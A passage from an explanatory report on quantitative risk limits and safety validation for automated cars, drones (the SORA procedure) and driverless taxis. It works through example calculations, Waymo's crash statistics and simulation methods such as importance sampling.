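| Slow pedestrian collision | 0.0000004 | 0.01 | 0.000000004 |
| Faster pedestrian collision | 0.00000002 | 0.3 | 0.000000006 |
| Total | | | 0.00000001 |

Together, the two types of collision use the whole limit, leaving nothing for passengers or for a motorcyclist who runs into the back of the car. Warg and colleagues write "less than" the limit, so the developer would need to do slightly better. Slow collisions are 20 times as common as faster ones but cause fewer deaths. If engineers halve the slow collisions, they prevent 0.000000002 deaths per hour and could allow faster collisions to become a third more common. They would then have to check the other classes of harm, because this change may increase severe injuries even if deaths stay constant.

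The result is sensitive to how likely a collision is to be fatal. If slow collisions kill 2% of victims instead of 1%, perhaps because the car operates near a care home, the total is 40% over the limit even though the car drives as before.

The limit is also strict compared with the army truck, whose brake failures alone killed 0.0001 people per truck in 2,000 hours. That is 0.00000005 deaths an hour, which is five times the limit.

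A numerical limit lets engineers combine causes of harm that the car industry normally analyses under separate standards. Under ISO 26262, engineers can pass a requirement rated A to thousands of software elements that each keep the rating A, even though their failures add up. If requirements are written as frequencies, engineers can add up the failure rates. They can also meet a demanding requirement with several imperfect sensors, provided that the sensors don't all fail to detect the same people.

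### Is the list of incidents complete?

Warg and colleagues say that developers can make the incident types "complete by definition", so that every conceivable incident belongs to one of them. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, do this with a category for all "other" losses. This works logically, because unusual situations don't need their own types. For example, hitting someone in a funeral procession counts as hitting a pedestrian, as does hitting someone in an animal costume.

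The Cruise accident, in which a driverless taxi hit a woman and then dragged her, is a harder test. The list includes the collision because she was a pedestrian. But a classification by impact speed doesn't account for the dragging, so an analyst would have underestimated her chance of severe injury. The accident also involved three parties, because a human driver had hit her first. Warg and colleagues "surmise" that developers can treat such cases as a sum of two-party incidents, and they admit that crashes that the car causes between other road users may be hard to define.

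The "other" category has a different weakness. It might include a passenger trapped in a burning car or an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car, so nobody can say what share of its incidents would be fatal or tell an engineer how to prevent them as a group. The category makes the list complete, but it doesn't meet Warg and colleagues' own criterion that an incident type should be useful to engineers.

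Completeness also gives little information about frequency. The frequency of pedestrian collisions is a sum over all the situations in which the car could hit a pedestrian, including the unlisted ones. In the earlier illustration, the truck's 20 unlisted hours a year caused between 0.0002 and 0.2 fatal accidents. Under the new limit, it may cause only 0.00002 deaths in its 2,000 hours of driving. If each accident kills one person, the unlisted situations alone would cause 10 to 10,000 times as many deaths as the limit allows. Even if the truck were perfectly safe at all other times, it could have no more than one fatal accident per million unlisted hours. The norm provides that target, which a list of hazards can't do, but it isn't evidence that the truck meets it.

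### Who sets the limits

Warg and colleagues do not specify the figures. They expect society and customers to set a political upper limit on acceptable harm, and the state of the art in industry and research to determine how low a limit developers can credibly promise to meet. They acknowledge that the method may seem controversial because it amounts to saying that "we're allowed to kill and injure these many persons per operational hour". They reply that existing standards already allow some deaths without stating how many. That seems right, and the public can at least dispute a published number.

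If the limit on harm were zero, no car could be driven. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers regulation of automated driving, gives physical wellbeing and mobility as examples of values that have to be balanced if society is to accept automated vehicles. An engineer at a car company has no special authority to decide how to balance them.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) sets the most concrete limits, using Swedish pedestrian injury data and an estimate of the total hours driven. It allows one impact below 10 kilometres an hour per 100,000 hours of driving. The limit becomes ten times stricter for each further 10 kilometres an hour, up to one impact above 40 kilometres an hour per billion hours. Accident data can show how much harm a country has tolerated, but not whether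 it should accept the same from automated cars.

An overall limit also does not restrict who gets hurt. The car in the worked example could meet its limit even if every person it killed were a child. Warg and colleagues say this would hardly be acceptable, even if children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make the wider point that a technology can reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people. They also want to rule out negligent driving by the computer, whatever the total risk. A developer could add separate limits for children or for people outside the car, but each one splits the permitted frequency further and is harder to verify.

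A limit per hour of driving also does not protect any particular person. One truck at the limit gives each of the 1,000 villagers a 1 in 50 million chance of being killed in a year, if they share the risk equally. A hundred such trucks in the same village raise that chance to 1 in 500,000, which is above the level that the Health and Safety Executive treats as broadly acceptable, even though every truck complies with the limit.

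### The burden moves to verification

Analysts who use the norm can set the car's safety requirements without first estimating its risk. They still have to show that the finished car meets those requirements, and for that they need most of the estimates they postponed. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that analysing scenarios remains useful during design.

Krook and colleagues still rely on the old estimates when they calculate how reliably a car must avoid pedestrians. They divide the average time between encounters by the average time required between impacts. They assume that on an urban road at 50 kilometres an hour, a pedestrian appears in the road once in 1,000 hours.

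| Impact speed (km/h) | At most one impact per | Allowed chance of impact per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10–20 | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20–30 | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30–40 | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 40 | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million |

If somebody steps out every 10 hours instead, as might happen near the village school, every allowed chance of harm becomes 100 times smaller. The developer needs to know how often people step out and, like the truck's supplier, has trouble choosing a reference class. The car can compensate by driving more slowly where there are many people, but only if its figures for that street are about right.

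Krook and colleagues want to replace some of the testing with mathematical proof. They build a model of the car and its surroundings, prove that no impact occurs as long as each part behaves as modelled, then set a maximum rate at which each part may depart from its model. A proof covers every case within the model, which no test programme can do, but someone still has to measure how often the parts, such as cameras, depart from their models on real streets.

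In their 2025 safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues say developers still need several things to complete a safety case of this kind, including reliable estimates of what the car's sensors can detect and a way to extend the method to every type of loss. They accept that some rare events have yet to happen, but expect crash statistics and independently collected data to give a good bound on the probability of such events. This seems optimistic for an automated car because, as Krook and colleagues observe, studies of human accidents don't cover the situations that human drivers already handle safely, and software may fail in those situations.

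Later work applies the limits to individual driving decisions. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pedestrian who steps into the road while another vehicle follows the car. Harder braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the car has to choose a speed and a braking force that keep both kinds of harm within their limits. A conventional analysis that rated the two hazards separately could easily miss this conflict. An earlier poster on the same problem, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues), found that the car could brake harder when nothing was following it.

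Verifying the limits by observation takes an enormous amount of driving. A fleet of 100 trucks, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would need 500 years to cover the 100 million hours in which the worked example permits one death. Simulation is faster but can still take a huge number of runs. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) ran 193 million simulations to get reference figures for a cruise control whose view they had cut to 30 metres, and judged that the unrestricted version would need billions.

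## Drones: estimating risk from the people exposed

A drone that loses power falls, so an analyst who knows its size, its speed and how many people are below can estimate how many it will hit, whatever caused the failure. A car collision depends on what the car does among other road users, which is partly why verifying a car's limits takes so much driving. Drones, like uncrewed ships, carry nobody, so everyone at risk is outside them.

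The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation authorities, turned this into a procedure called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It applies to flights that are risky enough to need permission but do not need the full certification required of an airliner. Version 2.5 of JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* is dated 13 May 2024.

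Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted a UK version of the Specific Operation Risk Assessment (SORA) on 3 March 2025 (UK CAA, *CAA Decision to amend Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material*, 2025). It took effect on 23 April (Mortimer, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, 2025). The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* sets out the full procedure. The CAA issued a decision to amend the procedure on 3 July 2026 (UK CAA, *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance*, 2026), and the changes took effect on 1 October. They mainly concern evidence, precautions and ways of keeping a drone inside its permitted area.

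### From loss of control to deaths

SORA starts from loss of control. JARUS defines this as a state in which the outcome depends largely on luck, or which the crew's contingency procedures could not handle. The analyst does not have to list the possible causes, such as a flat battery, a broken propeller or a software fault.

Like the Swedish limits for cars, SORA begins with a permitted frequency of harm. There must be less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the flight. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to such people than crewed aircraft do. The underlying formula is:

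**deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × people per square metre × area struck × chance of death if struck**

Suppose a drone loses control once in 10,000 hours over an area with 500 people per square kilometre. Suppose also that each crash strikes 20 square metres and kills everyone it hits.

- 500 people per square kilometre = 0.0005 people per square metre
- 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01 people struck per loss of control
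- 0.0001 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.000001 deaths per flight hour

That is one death per million hours, so the drone would need to do slightly better. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how often a drone can be allowed to lose control. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the limit for the same drone would be at most once in 100,000 hours. SORA uses the formula this way. The operator works out how many people are exposed, and that number determines how reliable the operation has to be.

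### Ground risk: size, speed and people

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) explain how to calculate the area a falling drone would strike. In the standard model, the drone comes down at 35 degrees to the horizontal. It can hit a standing person once it drops below 1.8 metres, so it sweeps a strip about 2.6 metres long before it touches the ground. The strip's width is the drone's width plus a person's width. For a drone one metre across, the formula gives about 5 square metres.

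Larger drones also slide, and the model counts the slide until the drone's energy falls to 290 joules, which EASA treats as the limit for a non-lethal blow to a limb. In *Example 1* of the documentation for CasEx, software that implements SORA's mathematics, the slide accounts for 78 of the 84 square metres struck by a 5-kilogram drone.

EASA lists a standard area for each size class: 6.5 square metres for drones up to 1 metre across, 65 for 3 metres, 650 for 8 metres, and up to 65,000 for 40 metres. The operator then finds the highest population density under the route and a margin around it, and looks up the initial ground risk class. These are the classes for the three smallest sizes, with the UK CAA's examples of each density.

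| People per square kilometre, up to | Example | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Land with a public footpath | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | Hamlet | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 500 | Village | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5,000 | Town | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 50,000 | City | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | City centre, large festival | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

Each step up means roughly ten times as many people struck per loss of control. The scores in the CasEx example fit a simple formula:

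**class = 1 + log₁₀(people struck per loss of control ÷ 0.000001)**

The drone in the worked example strikes 0.01 people on average, so it scores exactly 5, which puts it in class 5. Class 5 permits one loss of control in 10,000 hours, class 6 permits one in 100,000, and so on.

The table is more lenient than the formula at the top of each density band. A 3-metre drone that crashes in a village with 500 people per square kilometre, striking an area of 65 square metres, would hit 0.0325 people on average. The formula gives it a score of 5.5, but the table gives 5. If it lost control as often as class 5 permits, it would cause about three deaths per million hours, or fewer if some of the people were indoors or survived. Part of the difference is deliberate. The CasEx code that rebuilds the table subtracts 0.3 from every score, which halves the assumed risk, to compensate for cautious assumptions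 elsewhere.

Physics limits the severity of harm from a drone much more tightly than that of harm from software decisions. A drone weighing 250 grams and flying at 25 metres a second has about 78 joules of kinetic energy, well below 290, and JARUS puts it in class 1 wherever it flies. The analyst can also measure exposure from a map before the drone flies.

### Credit for precautions

An operator can lower the class by taking precautions, which JARUS calls mitigations. The class can drop by one or two points if people are sheltered by buildings, and by one or two if the operator restricts where and when the drone flies. Having an observer check that the ground is clear lowers it by one. Reducing the force of an impact, for example with a parachute, lowers it by one or two. Each one-point drop generally requires a 90% reduction in risk. If the final class is still above 7, the flight is too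 risky for SORA.

These credits are hardest to get for flights over many people, where they would matter most. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applied an earlier version of SORA to an urban delivery drone. The route crossed busy roads and crowded areas, so the operator could not claim a credit for flying over few people. None of the listed precautions applied directly, and the drone was assigned the second-highest of the six assurance levels.

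Since the 2026 changes, a UK operator can also lower the initial class by capping the drone's speed mechanically or in software, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*. If the flight computer fails, a mechanical cap should still hold, but a software cap might not, and the drone could then hit the ground faster than the analyst assumed.

### Air risk and the assurance level

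The operator also rates the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft, from "a" (minimal) to "d" (high). JARUS's limit is one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by eye, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The rating itself is qualitative. The UK CAA bases it mainly on the type of airspace, because encounter rates are hard to predict in a general model. It also assumes that any collision is catastrophic.

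The ground class and the air rating together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from 1 to 6. Suppose a 2.5-metre drone delivers parcels to the village in the truck example. Its initial ground class is 5, but sheltering reduces this to 4 if the drone is too light to break through a roof. It flies out of its pilot's sight in uncontrolled airspace, where a helicopter could appear low and without warning, so its air rating is "c". A ground class of 4 and an air rating of "c" give SAIL 4. If the operator can show that crewed aircraft hardly ever fly along the route because all of it is so close to buildings, the air rating may fall to "a" and the SAIL to 3.

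The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as the drone's design, maintenance, radio link, crew training and procedures. At SAIL 1, the operator must meet eight of them at low robustness and need not demonstrate the other nine. At SAIL 6, it must meet all 17 at high robustness. In general, low assurance requires only a declaration from the operator, medium assurance requires evidence such as test results, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check the claim. According to the British Standards Institution, in many cases where the UK rules call for a technical standard, nobody has yet identified one (Unmanned Airspace, *British Standards Institution publishes guide to UK SORA operations*).

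JARUS sets a separate requirement for drones that fly away. The operator considers the area the drone could reach in three minutes at full speed, using a distance of at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. For this area, JARUS uses the average population density instead of the highest, because it treats the direction of a flyaway as random.

### Crowds that move

The village holds a weekly market. Suppose 400 people gather in a square 50 metres across. A population map based on where people live still shows 500 people per square kilometre. Averaged over one cell of the 200-metre grid that JARUS suggests for low flights, the market crowd alone has a density of 10,000 per square kilometre. Averaged over the square itself, the density is 160,000. The delivery drone is in class 5, 7 or 8, depending on which figure the operator uses.

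Operators must have a procedure for spotting large outdoor gatherings within a kilometre of the flight area, but the size limits are 40,000 and 400,000 people, so the requirement covers a stadium crowd but not a village market or a funeral. The operator is still supposed to use the highest population density directly below the drone. A conscientious operator would ask when the market is held, but can't find out in advance about a crowd that gathers around a road accident.

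Using the highest density builds in some caution. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses the square in 2.5 seconds. If the rest of a ten-minute flight is over areas with 500 people per square kilometre, the average over the whole flight is only about 1,200. A drone that hovers over the square to lower a parcel spends longer there, so its average is higher.

Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* describes a finding by the drone operator FlyingBasket that fine-grained maps can also inflate the population density and so raise the SAIL unnecessarily. For example, a farmhouse with four residents has a density of 400 people per square kilometre on a 100-metre grid but 4 on a one-kilometre grid, a difference of two ground risk classes for a drone flying over it.

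Andrew Shelley, as summarised in C-UAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*, criticises SORA because its ground risk keeps rising even when the probability of a fatality does not. This need not be a mistake if the aim is to estimate how many people would die. A crash into a dense crowd may be almost certain to kill somebody, but a crash into an even denser crowd can kill more people.

### How often do drones lose control?

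The loss-of-control rate is the least well supported number in the formula. JARUS describes the SAIL as linking a maximum rate to a set of precautions, but also states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". Operators meet the safety objectives and do not have to demonstrate a rate. A commenter on an EASA document expected 1,000 losses of control per death for SAIL 3. At one death per million hours, that implies one loss of control in 1,000 hours. The actual rate for an operator who satisfies every objective at that level may be much higher or lower.

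The UK CAA tells its assessors to assume that an application using the UK method meets JARUS's target, but it is still working with JARUS to provide updated accident data and validate the assumptions behind that target. British approvals therefore rely on a link between objectives and deaths that the regulator is still checking.

Like the truck's brake failures, losses of control are at least common enough to check against records. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year and loses control once in 10,000 hours will have about ten losses of control a year, so engineers could discover within months that the true rate was ten times what they had assumed. But a rate measured in calm suburbs may not apply to a windy coast, and a software update could suddenly change it. SORA doesn't require analysts to list the causes of a crash, but the rate still has to include causes that nobody thought of.

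As with the Swedish limits, the risk to each villager grows with traffic. If delivery drones spend 10,000 hours a year above the village, which is slightly more than one drone overhead at all times, the permitted rate allows 0.01 deaths a year. If 1,000 villagers share that risk equally, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year, which is ten times the broadly acceptable level.

### When the drone chooses where to come down

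JARUS designed SORA for all levels of automation. But the formula multiplies the loss-of-control rate by the population density, which is valid only if where the drone comes down is independent of where people are. That assumption is reasonable for a falling object but fails when the drone's software picks a landing site.

Suppose the delivery drone has an emergency landing system that looks for flat, open ground. On market day, the drone lands in the crowded square in one emergency out of ten because the system mistakes it for a good site. Otherwise, the drone comes down at random over the village.

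- 0.1 × 0.16 people per square metre × 20 square metres = 0.32 people struck
- 0.9 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.009 people struck
- Total: about 0.33 people struck per loss of control

That is 33 times the figure for a drone that simply falls, even though the map and the loss-of-control rate are the same. A good landing system would steer away from people and reduce the risk below that of a falling drone. To tell whether a system raises or lowers the risk, the analyst has to estimate how often its software recognises a crowd. Perception errors make this hard to estimate, as they did for the truck.

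A drone can also hurt people without any emergency. For example, it could follow its route perfectly and lower a parcel onto a toddler in a garden while its crew believes the flight is under control. The UK CAA's definition of loss of control includes this because it covers any event that makes harm likely. But the chance of such an accident depends on whether the drone detects the child, which a population map doesn't show.

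The area struck is also less certain when a drone flies into the ground under power. A commenter told EASA that a drone could descend at a much shallower angle than the models assume, and strike a far larger area, either in such a crash or in a normal landing in the wrong place. The commenter suggested restricting the models to certain SAILs. EASA partly accepted the comment and clarified its definitions.

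SORA also covers only deaths, not non-fatal injuries, which UK Defence Standard 00-056 includes, or damage to critical infrastructure. JARUS excludes drones carrying weapons or other dangerous goods because, with an explosive payload, the area struck would depend on more than the drone's size and speed.

The formula would be of little use for estimating the risk from the army's supply truck. An analyst could count the people along the truck's route and calculate the width of road it sweeps, but nearly all of those people get out of its way or the truck stops for them. The number it hits depends on the few occasions when neither happens, and population density is a poor predictor of those.

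## Self-driving cars: estimates from road miles and simulation

The most direct way to estimate how often the supply truck would hit someone is to drive it and count the accidents. The count includes accidents from situations that nobody listed beforehand, as long as some happen during the test. Developers of self-driving cars have taken this approach furthest. They also use simulation, because serious accidents on the road are too rare to provide all the evidence they need.

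### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal accident in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). After n such miles, an engineer can ask how large r could be before so clean a record became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance of 5%, the calculation is short:

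- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
- r ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n per mile. The same rule works for hours or trips. If a robot makes 300 trips without injuring anyone, the upper bound is about one injury per 100 trips.

The 95% means that a car with a rate above the bound would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

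Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Britain's roads are safer, with one death per 192 million miles in the figures Koopman and Widen use, so the same demonstration there would take about 575 million miles.

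These distances are minimums, because they assume that nobody dies. One death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and the American distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is lower.

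Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before self-driving cars went on sale, that they were safe in terms of deaths. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so a large company can now cover the required distance. The army still cannot, because a fleet of 100 trucks would have to drive for 1,500 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the Swedish-style limit of one death in 100 million hours.

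### Using what engineers already know

The rule of 3/n leaves out everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. In a Bayesian analysis, they start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates, and use the mileage to update it. But a long record with no deaths contains little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. Even priors meant to be neutral differ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that Jeffreys' prior, a popular choice, puts more weight on rates near zero than a flat prior does.

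In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a way around this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to state only a few beliefs that evidence could support. These include their confidence that the car meets an engineering target, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers, and a minimum failure rate that no car could beat because, for example, a tyre can always burst on a motorway. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the method finds the one least favourable to the safety claim and calculates how much confidence in the claim remains.

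When nobody has died, the least favourable prior is simple. It assumes that if the car meets its target, it only just does so. It also assumes that if the car is too dangerous, it is only slightly over the limit, since a slightly dangerous car is the hardest to expose. If p is the limit and t is the target, the odds that the car is safe enough grow like this:

**odds after n miles = odds before × e^((p − t)n)**

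For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. The table shows the formula's results for the American death rate and for a target rate 100 times lower.

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets its target | Starting odds | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost as many miles as RAND estimated, but starting with 90% confidence reduces that to a quarter.

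The method starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, which is most of what the test was supposed to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simulation, from how similar systems with similar evidence turned out, or from a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Relying on a backup system might be reasonable for a railway brake, but the truck's backup system has to recognise when to stop, which again depends on perception in situations that nobody listed. Still, the method requires assessors to state their confidence openly, so critics can challenge it.

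Its conclusions also change sharply after an accident. The same group's theorem implies that one death raises the distance required by the assessor with 90% confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor said only that the car probably met its target, which is consistent with the car being nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not nearly perfect. Some assessors would find this increase excessive, and they could reduce the distance by justifying a more detailed prior.

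Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for showing that a rate is below a limit, though cautious for that purpose, can be too optimistic for estimating the average rate. Incomplete data can cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out a planned manoeuvre. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to guess how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even attempts to guess conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

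Better logs take work because someone has to judge what the right decision was. Once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts must reconstruct that from the recordings, so even a record of real driving can depend partly on simulation.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its moving taxis, whoever was at fault.

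| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures run to June 2026. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

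The benchmark is approximate. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark also differs by city. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in either city.

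*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. For crashes between vehicles at junctions, the rate of crashes with injuries was 96% below the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was 91% below it (interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase over the benchmark.

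The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On this measure, the taxis crashed 68% less often than people did and had 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample there was small.

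Newer safety equipment can make self-driving software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that reduces deaths by 10% only because every car has automatic emergency braking, while the software makes each car more dangerous than the same car with a person at the wheel. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compares its taxis with both newer human-driven cars and all human-driven cars. The taxis led to 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so newer equipment explains very little of the reduction.

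There is therefore strong evidence that these taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same cities. Researchers can't check other companies' records this way because, according to IIHS, those companies don't publish their mileage. They can compare only the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator, but it doesn't give crash rates.

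### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because it considers the distance, 271.3 million miles, too short for a statistically significant result. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024, which would mean about 3.3 deaths over that distance. If nobody had died in a crash with one of the taxis, the rule of 3/n would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, only just below the national rate. After a single death, the upper bound would be about 1.7, well above the national rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorways and country roads.

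A record with no events of a given kind is informative only if human drivers would have been expected to have about three or more over the same distance. For example, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta. Over the 8.6 million miles it has driven there, human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.9 such crashes. Taxis exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have no such crashes over that distance 15% of the time.

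The three crashes in the "serious injury or death" row give some information about deaths, because the row includes any fatal crash for which Waymo obtained a police report. Even if all three were fatal, the upper bound would be about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That bound makes a large increase in deaths unlikely but is far too high to show a decrease.

To claim a decrease in deaths, an analyst has to assume that deaths fall roughly in line with injuries. Some evidence supports this assumption. Waymo points out that its software doesn't drink, text or speed, and these habits cause many deaths. Its researchers also simulated real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But like other studies of human accidents, this one leaves out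 situations that people already handle safely.

Koopman and Widen also warn that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables the traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. Suppose a fleet causes 30 deaths in one day about once every ten years. It averages three deaths a year, but has roughly a 60% chance of causing none in its first five years. The 3/n rule would then give far too low a bound, because it holds only if accidents happen independently.

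### Simulating the dangerous moments more often

A simulator can produce rare events without waiting for them or hurting anyone. If it reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, however, nearly all of the simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Importance sampling removes much of the waste. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than they are on the road, and then reduce the weight of each resulting crash to compensate:

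**estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum over simulated trips of (crash × natural probability ÷ test probability)**

N is the number of simulated trips, and "crash" is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The natural probability is how likely that trip's situation is on real roads, and the test probability is how likely it is in the simulator.

Suppose a child runs out in front of the truck on one in 10,000 trips through the village, and the truck hits one in 100 of these children. The true rate is one collision in a million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce ten collisions. Instead, the engineers make a child run out on half of the simulated trips.

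- 2,000 simulated trips × 0.5 = 1,000 children
- 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 collisions
- weight of each collision = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002
- estimated rate = 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000001 collisions per trip

The estimate is correct and took 5,000 times fewer trips. With only ten collisions, a simulation this size would typically be off by about a third in either direction, but more trips would soon reduce that error.

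Statisticians used importance sampling long before self-driving cars existed, but a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues made it prominent in this field. They used machine learning to train simulated road users to create dangerous encounters when these were most informative. They tested a real automated car on a track among simulated vehicles and found that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

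Real roads present many situations besides the one with the child, and engineers don't know beforehand which of them are dangerous for a particular car. If they guess badly, a crash can occur in a situation that is rare in the simulator but common on the road. That crash then gets a very large weight, and the estimate jumps. Engineers can at least detect this error, because repeated simulations give different estimates.

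Errors in the natural probabilities are harder to see. If the simulation assumes that children run out once in 10,000 trips but they do so once in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. The probability has to come from observation, so the truck's supplier must again find a reference class.

The worst error comes from leaving a hazard out of the simulator. Suppose a man carrying a door crosses the road on one trip in 20,000, and the truck hits him one time in ten. That adds five collisions per million trips, five times as many as the collisions with children. If the simulator doesn't include him, the estimate stays at one per million, and simulating more trips makes it look more precise.

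A more varied simulator reduces this danger. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that generates continuous traffic instead of prepared scenarios, so its developers can find dangerous events they hadn't thought of. They used it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, a free self-driving system. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, the car crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

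A rate that high suggests serious faults in the planning software, but the rate on real roads may differ. The developers gave the software the true position of everything around it, so the test left out perception errors like those in the Tempe accident. Simulated road users might also be more aggressive, or worse at avoiding a collision, than real ones. One way to check the simulation would be to put a model of an ordinary human driver in the same traffic and see whether it crashed about once in 540,000 miles, as people do.

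### Ships in a simulator

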